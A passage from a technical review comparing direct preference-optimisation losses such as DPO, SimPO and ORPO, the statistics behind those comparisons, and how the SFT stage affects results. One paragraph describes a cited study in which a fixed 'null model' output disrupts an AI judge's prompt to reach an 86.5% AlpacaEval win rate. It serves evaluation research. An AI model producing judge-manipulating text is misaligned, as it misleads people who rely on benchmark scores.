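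This estimate can create a lead as well as remove one. In the Llama experiment with ArmoRM labels, DPO and SimPO had the same raw win rate, 47.5%. DPO's answers were longer, so the correction raised its win rate by only 0.7 points, compared with 6.2 for SimPO. SimPO's entire 5.5-point lead comes from this adjustment. The lead is real if the judge was rewarding padding, but if DPO's longer answers contained more useful material, the correction undervalued them. The regression can't distinguish these cases because it accounts for the length of an answer but not its content.

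Meng and colleagues write that SimPO's length-controlled score is consistently higher than its raw score, and they take this as evidence that SimPO doesn't exploit length. But in their own table, the Mistral instruct model's raw score (34.8%) is higher than its length-controlled score (32.1%).

Correcting for the length of answers does not correct for their style. As an example of SimPO's better answers, Meng and colleagues show two replies to a question about how to tell whether someone is interested in a conversation or just being polite. The DPO model wrote a numbered list of six signs, and the SimPO model sorted similar advice under headings. Meng and colleagues find the SimPO reply easier to read, and many people would agree. But a judge that favors headings would prefer that reply whether or not its advice was better.

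Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested an extreme case, a "null model" that returns the same text whatever the instruction. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, well above the 72.4% of the best SimPO model. They designed the text to disrupt the judge's prompt so that the judge misread which answers it was supposed to compare. Ordinary preference training is unlikely to produce such a text because the model never sees that prompt. The experiment is therefore not evidence that SimPO or any other method owes its results to cheating. But it shows that a high win rate does not prove the answers were good, and a far smaller flaw in the judge than the one they exploited would be enough to produce a gain of three or four points.

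OpenAI has retired the GPT-4 Turbo version that served as the Arena-Hard judge for the SimPO paper, so nobody can repeat those measurements exactly. Qu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to rescore the Llama 3 8B base models that Meng and colleagues had released, on both the original Arena-Hard questions and the harder second version.

| Model | Original score | Original questions, GPT-4.1 | Second version, GPT-4.1 |
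|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.3 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| DPO | 15.9 | 16.3 | 2.3 |
| SimPO | 23.4 | 20.1 | 1.8 |
| KTO | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.7 |
| ORPO | 10.8 | 12.4 | 1.1 |

Under the new judge, every preference-trained model scored below the SFT model it started from. Qu and colleagues conclude that results from the two judging setups may not be comparable, and they left Arena-Hard out of their main evaluation.

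Oddly, though, changing the judge on the original questions raised the SFT model's score from 3.3% to 26.4% but moved the four preference-trained models in the table by less than four points. If GPT-4.1 simply gave higher scores overall, the other models would have risen too. It may score the SFT model's shorter answers especially highly, or something may have gone wrong with that model in either test. Human comparisons of the same answers could show which explanation is right. SimPO still leads DPO on the original questions with the new judge, by 3.8 points instead of 7.5. On the second version, DPO is half a point ahead, with overlapping error margins.

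## Direct alignment methods compared under one protocol

In Qu and colleagues' rerun, SimPO's lead over DPO fell from 3.8 points to 0.5, but they were promoting their own method. Two other studies compare many losses without introducing a new one. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight losses separately but trained only one model at each setting, so they couldn't measure how much a score changes from one training run to the next. Li repeated the training with five random seeds but gave each of 20 losses a single setting, so a low score could mean that the loss is weak or that it was badly tuned.

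| | Gorbatovski and colleagues | Li |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B, each after SFT | Qwen 2.5 Instruct at 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B |
| Preference data | UltraFeedback, Reddit summaries, mathematics | The model's own answers to GSM8K training problems |
| Settings tried per loss | 7 to 36 on Llama 3.1 8B | 1 |
| Training runs per setting | 1 | Up to 5 |
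| Computing time | 651 GPU-days (A100) | About 235 GPU-hours (H100) |

### Eight losses on Llama 3.1 8B

For their main experiment, Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on UltraChat and then trained copies of that SFT model on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with a different loss for each copy. They removed the SFT terms from ORPO and ASFT, so all eight methods had the same two stages. For each method, they searched a grid of at least six values of $\beta$ and, in most cases, four learning rates.

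| Method | Kind | Runs | Best $\beta$ | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Mean of best three runs | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | Pairwise | 24 | 0.5 | 28.3 | 25.7 | 20.9 | 5.52 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 18 | 0.001 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 19.1 | 5.22 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 7 | 1.0 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 21.5 | 5.31 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 18 | 0.003 | 26.8 | 26.2 | 19.0 | 5.31 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 36 | 0.0003 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 15.1 | 5.09 |
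| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 24 | 0.0003 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 15.2 | 5.14 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 28 | 0.003 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 17.3 | 5.16 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 24 | 0.1 | 20.8 | 20.3 | 13.5 | 4.96 |

Every loss at least doubled the SFT model's 10.3% win rate on AlpacaEval 2. All four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones on each test. The smallest gap in length-controlled win rate between the two groups was 3.6 points, between DPO and NCA, which is about three standard errors if the two models' errors are independent.

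Unequal tuning doesn't explain the split between pairwise and pointwise methods. The hyperparameter grids total 67 runs for the pairwise methods and 112 for the pointwise ones. Each reported figure is a method's highest AlpacaEval score, so the extra runs should have helped the pointwise methods. SimPO, a pairwise method, reached 27.7% with seven runs, all at one learning rate.

The learning rates are a better reason for caution. NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero all did best at the lowest rate in the grid, $3\times10^{-7}$, and DPO and IPO did best at the highest, $10^{-6}$, so all five might have improved at rates outside the grid.

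The ranking among the pairwise methods means little. ORPO comes first on AlpacaEval by less than a tenth of a point, but the average of its best three runs is the lowest of the four methods. SimPO leads DPO by 0.8 points on AlpacaEval, which is much closer to Qu and colleagues' result than to Meng and colleagues', but it leads by 2.5 points on Arena-Hard. DPO's best $\beta$ was 0.003, below the range either team searched.

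### What the permutation test can show

Gorbatovski and colleagues check the split with a permutation test. If being pairwise had nothing to do with quality, any four of the eight methods would be equally likely to have that label. The p-value is the share of the 70 possible groups of four that lead the remaining methods by at least as much as the pairwise methods did. When the pairwise methods take the top four places, no other group does as well, so the p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014, the lowest this test can give.

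On the 8B model, the two AlpacaEval win rates, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench all reach this floor of 0.014. But a clean split gives that value whether the gap is a tenth of a point or five points. A Bonferroni correction for four tests lowers the 5% threshold to 0.0125, which is below the smallest p-value this test can give. That correction is too strict here, because the four measures are taken on the same eight models and tend to agree. For the same reason, the four results are not independent confirmations.

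The test also assumes the eight losses are a random draw from all possible losses. Repeating the experiment on another model guards against a lucky training run, but ASFT and NCA will do badly every time if they have some weakness unrelated to being pointwise. Comparing losses that use the same score avoids this problem. For example, ORPO and ASFT both use the log-odds score, and ORPO leads by 7.4 points on AlpacaEval.

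Gorbatovski and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in mathematics, using the AlphaPO score in both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. On Qwen 2.5 14B, the pairwise version averaged 31.6% across six tests and the pointwise version 29.2%. On the 7B model, the difference was only 0.2 points. With a second score, from a DPO variant that uses a different divergence, the pairwise version led by 0.9 points at 14B and 0.3 at 7B. These comparisons are stronger evidence than the p-values because the losses differ in fewer other ways.

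### Smaller models, summaries and mathematics

The split is not universal.

| Model and test | Pairwise methods | Pointwise methods |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 10.6 to 11.4 | 10.3 to 10.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TL;DR summaries | 90.2 to 91.6 | 87.2 to 92.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 26.8 to 28.3 | 20.8 to 23.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, average of six mathematics tests | 28.9 to 30.2 | 28.4 to 29.4 |
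| Qwen 2.5 14B, average of six mathematics tests | 31.5 to 32.8 | 30.8 to 31.0 |

On the 3B model, the pairwise methods still take the top four places for raw win rate and Arena-Hard, with an average lead of about 1.5 points. The two groups overlap on length-controlled win rate and are level on MT-Bench.

The summarisation test has little room to show differences between the methods. GPT-4o judged summaries of 500 posts, and seven of the eight methods won more than 90% of the time. The standard error at that level is about 1.3 percentage points, so only ASFT is clearly behind. APO-Zero, a pointwise method, scored highest.

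On Mistral 7B, every pairwise method again beats every pointwise one, but SimPO is only 0.6 points ahead of Cal-DPO in length-controlled win rate. Gorbatovski and colleagues report standard errors of around 0.1 points for these scores, which looks far too small because the errors for Llama 3.1 8B on the same 805 instructions are about 0.8.

The mathematics tests don't need AI judges because a program can check the final answers. At 14B, the pairwise methods lead on average, but Cal-DPO, a pointwise method, has the highest GSM8K score at 87.6%, just ahead of DPO at 87.3%. The clearest gap is on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, where the pairwise methods score 54% to 55% and the pointwise methods 50% to 51%.

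Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged the mathematics results over four seeds. The untrained base models also vary across seeds, so the seeds must have changed the sampling of answers rather than the training. How much retraining would change the scores is unknown. This matters at 14B, where the weakest pairwise method is only 0.5 points ahead of the strongest pointwise one.

They suggest that the split appears on tasks of intermediate difficulty for the model, and attribute it to the way pointwise losses adjust the part of the score that all responses to a prompt share. The results above fit this explanation, but they can't serve as a test of it because it was proposed in response to them.

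### Adding beta to ORPO and ASFT

Gorbatovski and colleagues added a $\beta$ parameter to ORPO and ASFT. Tuning it, instead of leaving it at 1, raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points on TL;DR and by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval with the 8B model. ORPO's win rate rose by 7.0 and 3.5 points, respectively.

ASFT gained so much because a smaller $\beta$ balances its two terms. The gradient of the modified preference loss on one pair is

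$$-\beta\Big[\big(1-\sigma(\beta o_w)\big)\nabla_\theta o_w-\sigma(\beta o_l)\,\nabla_\theta o_l\Big].$$

In the earlier worked example, the log-odds were −1.855 for the chosen response and −2.949 for the rejected one. At $\beta=1$, the weight on raising the chosen log-odds is 0.86 and the weight on lowering the rejected log-odds is 0.05, so ASFT mostly trains the model to imitate the chosen response. At $\beta=0.1$, the best value on the 8B model, the weights are closer, at 0.55 and 0.43.

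As $\beta$ approaches zero, both weights approach one half and the gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of ORPO's preference term. On TL;DR, ASFT did best at $\beta=0.001$, where the two directions are almost the same and ASFT is in effect a pairwise loss.

Gorbatovski and colleagues prove a similar result for the other methods, whose gradients align in direction with DPO's as $\beta$ approaches zero. The theorem holds for NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero, so any difference between these methods and DPO has to come from settings where $\beta$ is large enough for the losses to respond differently to the scores. The theorem also includes SimPO, but it does not hold there in general because only SimPO normalises for length. If the two responses differ in length, SimPO's gradient points in a different direction from DPO's however small $\beta$ is.

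On the 8B model, ORPO's gain from tuning $\beta$ and its first place in the table both depend on a single run. That run scored 28.3%, which is 3.5 points above ORPO's best run at $\beta=1$ (24.8%). ORPO's best three runs average 25.7%, and the average would be higher if any other run in the grid had beaten 24.8%. Repeating the top run with a new seed would have taken little compute and would have shown whether its score was luck.

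The changes bring ORPO level with two-stage methods like DPO, but ASFT is still 6.0 points behind DPO on the 8B model after tuning. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that both methods catch up.

### Twenty losses without tuning

Li started from Qwen 2.5 Instruct models, which had already been through extensive post-training, and trained them on preference pairs made from their own answers to GSM8K problems. All losses used the same code, optimizer and learning rate ($10^{-6}$). Training was short, at about 150 updates of eight pairs each. The largest comparison covered 20 losses, including DPO, on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Eleven scored above DPO on GSM8K and eight scored below it.

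| Loss | Mean accuracy over five seeds | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2 | 1.6 | +2.4 | 0.093 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | Below 0.0001 |

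With 19 comparisons against DPO, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.0026. Only SimPO meets this threshold, and it is worse than DPO. Li concludes that none of the variants improves on DPO and that the choice of loss makes a difference of about one point.

The experiment had little chance of detecting a one-point improvement, though Li claims the chance was 80%. DPO's scores have a standard deviation of 2.27 points. If a variant's scores vary as much, the standard error of the difference between two five-run means is $2.27\sqrt{2/5}=1.44$ points. The corrected threshold requires a t-statistic of about 4.3, so the observed difference must exceed 6.2 points. A variant that was truly one point better would pass in about one in a hundred experiments. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 150 seeds per loss.

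Some methods could therefore easily be better even though none was significantly better. Without the correction, the 95% interval for ORPO's lead runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. The table also provides no obvious basis for the estimate that losses differ by about one point, since the means range from 45.8% to 53.9% even without SimPO and AlphaPO.

ORPO's ranking may be due to its SFT term rather than its preference term, since SFT alone reached 54.4% at this size. SFT trained on the correct solutions from GSM8K, while the preference methods trained on pairs of the model's own answers, so SFT's advantage over DPO comes partly from better data.

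Li did not tune the variants, arguing that practitioners usually run the published defaults. But some settings were far from any that the methods' inventors had used, as with SimPO, discussed below. Li's claim that Cal-DPO's training was pathological is also doubtful. Li bases it on a loss between 10 and 45, but under the formula given earlier, with $\beta=0.1$, the loss starts at 50.7 and falls as the log-ratios approach their targets of ±5, so values in that range would be normal.

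### The seed bug

The five seeds may not have produced five different training runs. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which shuffles the data and divides it among processors, has its own seed, and Li's code did not set it to the run's seed. As a result, runs that should have differed read the same examples in the same order and ended with identical models. Li discovered this after the runs, disclosed it and retrained five methods at 1.5B with three working seeds each.

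The ranking of the five methods stayed the same, but some scores changed considerably. DPO's accuracy fell from 51.2% to an average of 49.1%, and SimPO's from 43.4% to 38.7%. For both methods, the original score was higher than all three new ones. On the 3B model, two DPO runs with different seeds scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

The comparison of 20 losses may still contain the bug. Li writes that 12 of the 20 each finished with exactly the same loss value under all five seeds, as they would if the seeds had no effect. Identical models that always pick the most probable token should also get identical test scores, but all 20 losses show a spread in accuracy of at least 0.6 points. Either the scores and the loss values come from different runs, or something other than training caused the spread. If DPO's real spread were 0.6 points, as in the retrained runs, the detection threshold would fall from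 6.2 points to a little under 2, still well above the one point claimed.

### SimPO's jump from last to first

In Li's study, SimPO has the lowest accuracy of the five offline methods on the small models and the highest at 7B. The main measure, strict match, gives credit only for a correct answer in the expected format. A more flexible rule takes a number from any suitable place in the output. The table below gives the GSM8K scores.

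| | 1.5B, strict | 3B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.2 | Not run | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

At Li's settings for SimPO, $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the weight on a pair's gradient is 0.62 when the two mean log-probabilities are equal and 0.60 when the average chosen token is 2.7 times as probable as the average rejected one. SimPO therefore weights pairs it already ranks correctly almost as heavily as the others, and it has no reference model to limit how far the policy moves. Rafailov and colleagues' unweighted baseline, which produced text that repeated the word "when", had much the same design.

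When tuning SimPO for mathematics with Qwen models, Gorbatovski and colleagues chose $\beta=20$ at both 7B and 14B, 200 times Li's value of 0.1. This may still be too low, since 20 was the highest value they tried. *Pre-DPO* (2025), whose search ranges follow the SimPO paper, tried 2.0 and 2.5. So 0.1 is DPO's usual default rather than SimPO's. *$\xi$-DPO* (2026) argues that SimPO's $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are generally hard to choose, and replaces them with a single setting computed from the data.

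The low scores on the small models are therefore weak evidence against SimPO. But the 7B run used the same settings and came first, so tuning alone can't explain the reversal.

Answer formatting accounts for much of the difference. Under the flexible rule, DPO leads at 7B with 85.0%, and SimPO drops to fourth of the five methods with 81.0%. SimPO is the only one whose flexible score is lower than its strict score at that size. The flexible rule in the standard test software takes the last number in the output, so it's more likely that SimPO's model often gave the right answer in the right format and then kept writing. Li instead takes the lower score as a sign of exceptionally good formatting.

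Formatting is the main factor in the 3B results as well. The untrained 3B model scores 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the flexible one. SFT raises the strict score to about 18%, and DPO also improves on the untrained model by that measure. Under the flexible rule, every method makes the model much worse, with scores of 44.3% after SFT, 42.9% after DPO and 40.6% after SimPO.

The 7B models were trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, while the main runs at 3B and below updated all the weights. Li trained the 3B model both ways to separate the effect of LoRA from that of size. The results were almost the same, so Li concluded that size caused the reversal.

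That control is weak, since LoRA could make no difference at 3B and still matter at 7B, and there is no 7B run without it. Some of the 3B scores are also suspiciously identical across training methods. SimPO scored 6.90% with LoRA, with full training, and again with full training after the seed fix. SFT scored 18.04% both with LoRA and in the original full run. Different training methods can produce the same number of correct answers by chance, but two exact ties on a test of 1,319 problems raise the possibility that some of these scores come from the same model.

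### Online reinforcement learning on GSM8K and MATH

Li also tested three forms of GRPO. At 1.5B, SGRPO, the version with a token-by-token loss, had the best GSM8K score of any method at 58.0%, which was 3.6 points above SFT and 8.9 above DPO. Its standard deviation over three seeds was only 0.6 points, so retraining noise is unlikely to explain the lead.

The other two online reinforcement learning methods did badly. GSPO, which computes its loss over whole responses, reached 39.6%, and CISPO collapsed to 5.2%, so the average of all three would be well below DPO. SGRPO also took about 84 minutes on two GPUs, compared with 20 minutes on one for DPO, and trained on newly sampled answers instead of a fixed set of pairs. Its lead over DPO therefore reflects the whole procedure, including the extra data and computation. At 0.5B, SGRPO was slightly behind DPO.

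On MATH, the five methods tested at 1.5B all scored between 26.5% and 27.0%, with SGRPO fourth. With 5,000 problems, the standard error of one score is about 0.6 points, more than the whole range, so these scores don't establish a ranking, although Li describes them as a change in the ranking. They do show that SGRPO's large advantage on GSM8K, the dataset it was trained on, did not carry over to harder problems. The trained models' average scores on three tests of general reasoning were also close, within half a point of each other.

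### Agreement between the two studies, and further replications

The studies agree that DPO is hard to beat with another pairwise loss. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the three alternatives scored 1.4 points higher than a tuned DPO, and in the mathematics experiments on Qwen, DPO had the highest average at both model sizes. The studies also agree that results on small models poorly predict results on larger ones.

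On GSM8K with Qwen 2.5 7B, Gorbatovski and colleagues found SimPO 4.0 points behind DPO. Li, using the same model, found SimPO 4.0 points behind under the flexible scoring rule but 2.0 points ahead under another. The two studies therefore agree on the direction of the difference under the flexible rule, but the identical size is a coincidence, given how much else differed between them.

Studies disagree over how much the loss matters. Li's estimate of one point is hard to reconcile with the 5.1-point average gap between pairwise and pointwise methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Li did not group the losses into pairwise and pointwise, and the 1.5B results show no such split, since Cal-DPO and KTO, both pointwise, score above DPO, which is pairwise. This fits the overlap Gorbatovski and colleagues found on smaller models, but it is hard to interpret without tuning.

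Smaller comparisons mostly support DPO. *PORT* (2024) tuned each method separately on preference pairs for arithmetic reasoning and got GSM8K scores of 58.9% for DPO, 56.4% for IPO, 55.4% for ORPO and 54.6% for KTO. The gap between DPO and IPO could be noise on a test of this size, but nothing here suggests that the variants are better. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) ran a preliminary check on writing product reviews, in which IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO did not consistently beat DPO. The check's measures include word overlap with real reviews, a crude test of quality.

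*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark that compared algorithms across a range of tasks, rewards and settings. Li reports that it covered 17 algorithms and 3,500 runs, but points out that it used only one model size and so can't show whether rankings change with model size.

DPO's best score may be harder to reach than those of its rivals, though the evidence is mixed. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) ran a grid search over DPO, a length-normalised version of DPO, and SimPO. The three methods' best models scored within 0.05 points of one another on average, but DPO's performance fell sharply between its best model and the top quarter of its runs, while the other two dropped less. Someone who can do only a few runs might reasonably prefer SimPO even if a full search would show no difference. Gorbatovski and colleagues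 report something closer to the opposite, that losses with a reference policy are generally more stable across settings.

Hyperparameters copied from another project are less reliable than those found by a search. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) covers five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and three Llama models. It finds that DPO's results depend on the learning rate and $\beta$ together, and that good settings do not reliably transfer between model sizes or preference datasets. The best $\beta$ for DPO also varied widely across Gorbatovski and colleagues' six experiments, from 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B to 0.1 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Li, by contrast, used 0.1 at every model size.

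## Experiments that vary the supervised fine-tuning stage

The starting model may matter as much as the hyperparameters. In their main comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the same SFT stage before training with each of the eight losses, including ORPO and ASFT, which were designed to make that stage unnecessary. Because these two losses include an SFT term, a single run from a base model should teach it both how to answer and which answers are better.

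SFT might help preference training in three ways. It might teach the model the format of a good answer, including when to stop. If so, a little SFT should be enough, and a model that already works as a chatbot should gain little from more. SFT might also bring the model's own output closer to the responses in the preference pairs, so that what it learns from the pairs carries over to its own output. In that case, SFT on text similar to the pairs should help most. Finally, DPO and similar methods normally use the SFT model as their reference policy, and a better reference might improve training, though this can't help methods that don't use a reference.

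### ORPO and ASFT in one stage and in two

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared one-stage and two-stage training on Llama 3.1 8B, using UltraFeedback for both stages. The separate SFT stage used the chosen responses from the preference pairs, so it added no new text. One-stage training made one or two passes over the data, while two-stage training made one pass of SFT and one of preference training.

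| Starting model | Loss | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SFT only | 6.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Base | ORPO with SFT term | 14.8 | 10.3 | 8.4 |
| Base | ASFT with SFT term | 14.5 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| After SFT | ORPO with SFT term | 13.4 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| After SFT | ASFT with SFT term | 11.4 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| After SFT | ORPO without SFT term | 24.1 | 17.8 | 15.3 |
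| After SFT | ASFT without SFT term | 16.4 | 11.9 | 10.6 |
| After SFT | DPO | 23.4 | 20.0 | 17.5 |

ORPO's length-controlled win rate rises from 14.8% with one-stage training to 24.1% with two-stage training, which brings it roughly level with DPO. ORPO is 0.7 points ahead on that measure, while DPO is 2.2 points ahead on each of the other two measures. ASFT gains only 1.9 points and stays well behind.

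Gorbatovski and colleagues credit the separate SFT stage for the gains, but their results suggest that the gains depended on removing the SFT term from the loss. The two-stage versions of ORPO and ASFT start from an SFT model and also drop that term. When ORPO started from the SFT model but kept the term, it scored 13.4%, slightly less than in one stage. Under the same conditions, ASFT fell from 14.5% to 11.4%.

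A likely reason is that the SFT term keeps pulling the policy toward imitating the chosen responses, and a model trained only to imitate them scores 6.7%. At $\lambda=1$, the preference-term weight in the best one-stage runs, the SFT term supplies more than three quarters of ORPO's upward push on the chosen tokens in the earlier example pair. This would also explain ASFT's small gain. Its preference term contains its own SFT loss, so dropping the separate SFT term at $\lambda=1$ only halves the weight on imitation.

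The loss needs an SFT term unless the model has already learned to answer prompts. Gorbatovski and colleagues also applied the losses without SFT terms to the raw base model, and the results were much worse than when the model first received even a small amount of SFT.

One-stage ORPO may be somewhat better than its score here suggests, because its best $\lambda$ and best learning rate were both the highest values tried, but it would need nine more points to close the gap.

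### The text and amount of SFT data

Gorbatovski and colleagues used UltraChat instead of UltraFeedback for SFT in their main comparison, which allows a rough test of whether the SFT text should resemble the preference pairs. Before preference training, the UltraChat model scored 10.3% and the UltraFeedback model scored 6.7%. DPO added 16.5 points to the UltraChat model's score and 16.7 to the UltraFeedback model's, so the UltraChat model stayed ahead, and UltraFeedback's closer match to the pairs made no visible difference to DPO's gain.

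By contrast, with $\beta$ fixed at 1 and no SFT term, ORPO and ASFT both improved the UltraFeedback model more than the UltraChat model. ORPO added 17.4 points to the UltraFeedback model's score and 14.5 to the UltraChat model's, while ASFT added 9.7 and 2.3. So for these two losses, it may matter how close the SFT data is to the preference pairs. However, UltraChat is also more than three times as large as UltraFeedback, and DPO may have been tuned differently between the experiments.

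A better SFT dataset can also keep its advantage after DPO. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) compares three SFT mixtures on Llama models, and TuluTalk gave the best results both after SFT and after DPO. The experiment used only DPO, so it can't show whether the SFT mixture changes how preference methods rank.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the effect of data quantity by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on seven portions of UltraChat, from 1% (2,079 dialogues) to 100% (207,865). They then trained each SFT model with all eight losses. With about 10% of the data, every method reached at least 95% of its full-data score on AlpacaEval 2. This result fits the format explanation, since a model needs relatively few examples to learn what an answer looks like.

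It doesn't show that the ranking has stopped changing by then. A method with a 28% win rate could lose 5% of it, or 1.4 points, and still meet the 95% criterion. That is about the gap between the best and worst pairwise methods with full SFT.

The ranking changed with less SFT data. With 1% to 5% of the data, DPO and IPO did best. At 3%, ASFT, which came last with full SFT, beat the other pointwise methods as well as ORPO and SimPO. Pairwise methods generally beat pointwise ones only above 5%.

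Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that DPO and IPO use a reference policy, whereas ORPO and SimPO don't. But this can't be the whole explanation, because NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero also use one, and all three fell behind ASFT at 3%. Tuning may also be a cause, since each method used the settings that had worked best after full SFT, and some of those settings may suit a weak starting model better than others.

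*From SFT to RL* (2026) finds nearly the opposite order on a different task, detecting security flaws in code. It varies the number of passes over the SFT data before DPO or ORPO training. ORPO depended less on SFT, but DPO improved more with each additional pass and eventually overtook ORPO.

The two results may be compatible. The vulnerability study seems to have used the original form of ORPO, whose SFT term could make up for a short SFT stage during preference training, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues had removed that term. "ORPO" in a comparison can therefore mean either of two losses that depend on the SFT stage to quite different degrees. More passes over the same examples may also have a different effect from more examples.

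### Training without SFT

An earlier experiment left out the stage altogether. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with four methods, both directly from the pretrained model and after SFT on UltraChat. They also trained Mistral's own instruct model, which came from a later release. CPO, one of the four, combines a comparison of log-probabilities with an SFT term and uses no reference policy. These are the MT-Bench scores:

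| Starting model | DPO | IPO | KTO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 4.92 | 3.11 | 6.10 | 6.06 |
| After SFT | 6.75 | 6.18 | 6.65 | 6.40 |
| Instruct model | 7.51 | 7.60 | 7.51 | 7.08 |

The methods' scores span three points without SFT but less than 0.6 points after it, and DPO moves from third place to first. IPO ranks last both without SFT and after it. It ranks first when training starts from the instruct model, although the top three scores there are too close for the order to mean much.

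Saeidi and colleagues conclude that KTO and CPO don't need SFT, but both scored higher with it, by 0.55 and 0.34 points respectively. The loss functions may explain why skipping SFT hurts these two methods less than it hurts DPO and IPO. CPO's SFT term and KTO's separate reward for good responses both push the model to produce such responses. DPO and IPO can reduce their losses without making good responses more likely, so they give a pretrained model little help in learning how to answer.

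SFT lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. All four methods scored 2.6 to 3.5 points higher without the UltraChat stage, so skipping SFT would look better if MMLU were the only measure.

Later work mostly agrees that DPO is a poor substitute for SFT. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) reports that DPO alone often fails to beat a large SFT model, and that ORPO seems to depend less on starting from an SFT model. The paper uses DPO and ORPO as baselines for a new method, so its experiments were not mainly about either result. In *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025), DPO alone also does worse than SFT on OPT-350M, while DPO after SFT does better than SFT alone. But SFT made two passes over the data, while DPO made only one and used LoRA, so the amount of training may account for part of the gap. The base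 model also often wrote poor or empty responses, which DPO cannot directly correct.

DPO can sometimes work without a prior SFT stage. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) tested a model about the size of GPT-2 on paraphrase detection and on continuing Shakespeare's sonnets. It found that DPO could match the accuracy of competitive SFT without SFT first when the preference pairs closely matched the supervised task. This makes sense for paraphrase detection, where the only possible answers are yes and no, so making the right one more probable relative to the wrong one is almost the same as training on the right one. Open-ended questions have many possible answers outside the pair, and DPO can move probability to any of them.

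### Starting from a chat model

If SFT only taught format, it should do little for a model that already chats well. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) tests this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Gemma 3 4B, which Alibaba and Google had already fine-tuned as chat models. The training data was 4,000 responses that GPT-5.1 wrote for adult or child readers. SFT trained the models to imitate these responses, and DPO used the same ones as the chosen half of its pairs, so here too the SFT stage added no text that DPO didn't also use.

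They also tested a method they call "direct reward", which is online reinforcement learning with GRPO, not a direct alignment algorithm. "Direct" means that the reward is the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores that a larger Gemma model gives each response. The method uses no preference pairs, so its results don't show how RLHF and DPO compare on the same preferences.

Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared each trained model with the chat model it came from, on 400 prompts for each audience. It judged every pair of answers in both orders, and Wiliński and colleagues left out the cases where the verdict changed with the order. These are the win rates against the original chat model:

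| Training | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 79.0 | 50.1 |
| DPO from the chat model | 46.9 | 47.1 |
| DPO after SFT | 82.0 | 54.2 |
| Direct reward from the chat model | 72.4 | 68.4 |
| Direct reward after SFT | 73.8 | 75.9 |

On Qwen, DPO's win rate rises from 46.9% to 82.0% when SFT comes first, but most of the difference is due to SFT, which reaches 79.0% without any preference training. DPO adds three points, about 1.4 standard errors if the two results are independent. Direct reward hardly depends on the starting point, with a win rate of 72.4% from the chat model and 73.8% after SFT. The 73.8% is 5.2 points below the SFT model it started from, so optimising the grader's scores undid some of SFT's gain, as measured by the judge.

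On Qwen, the method that scores higher therefore depends on whether the model first goes through SFT. Direct reward scores much higher when training starts from the chat model, while DPO scores higher after SFT. On Gemma, direct reward scores higher from both starting points. Gemma was level with the original model after SFT, yet direct reward then reached 75.9%, compared with 68.4% without SFT. Apparently, SFT can make a model easier to improve without making the model itself win more comparisons.

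Wiliński and colleagues warn that these figures aren't head-to-head rankings. Each model was compared with the original chat model, so one with a higher win rate might still lose to one with a lower rate. The win rates also depend on how ties are counted. For direct reward on Gemma without SFT, 455 of the 800 comparisons had no consistent winner, and counting each as half a win would lower its rate from 68.4% to 57.9%.

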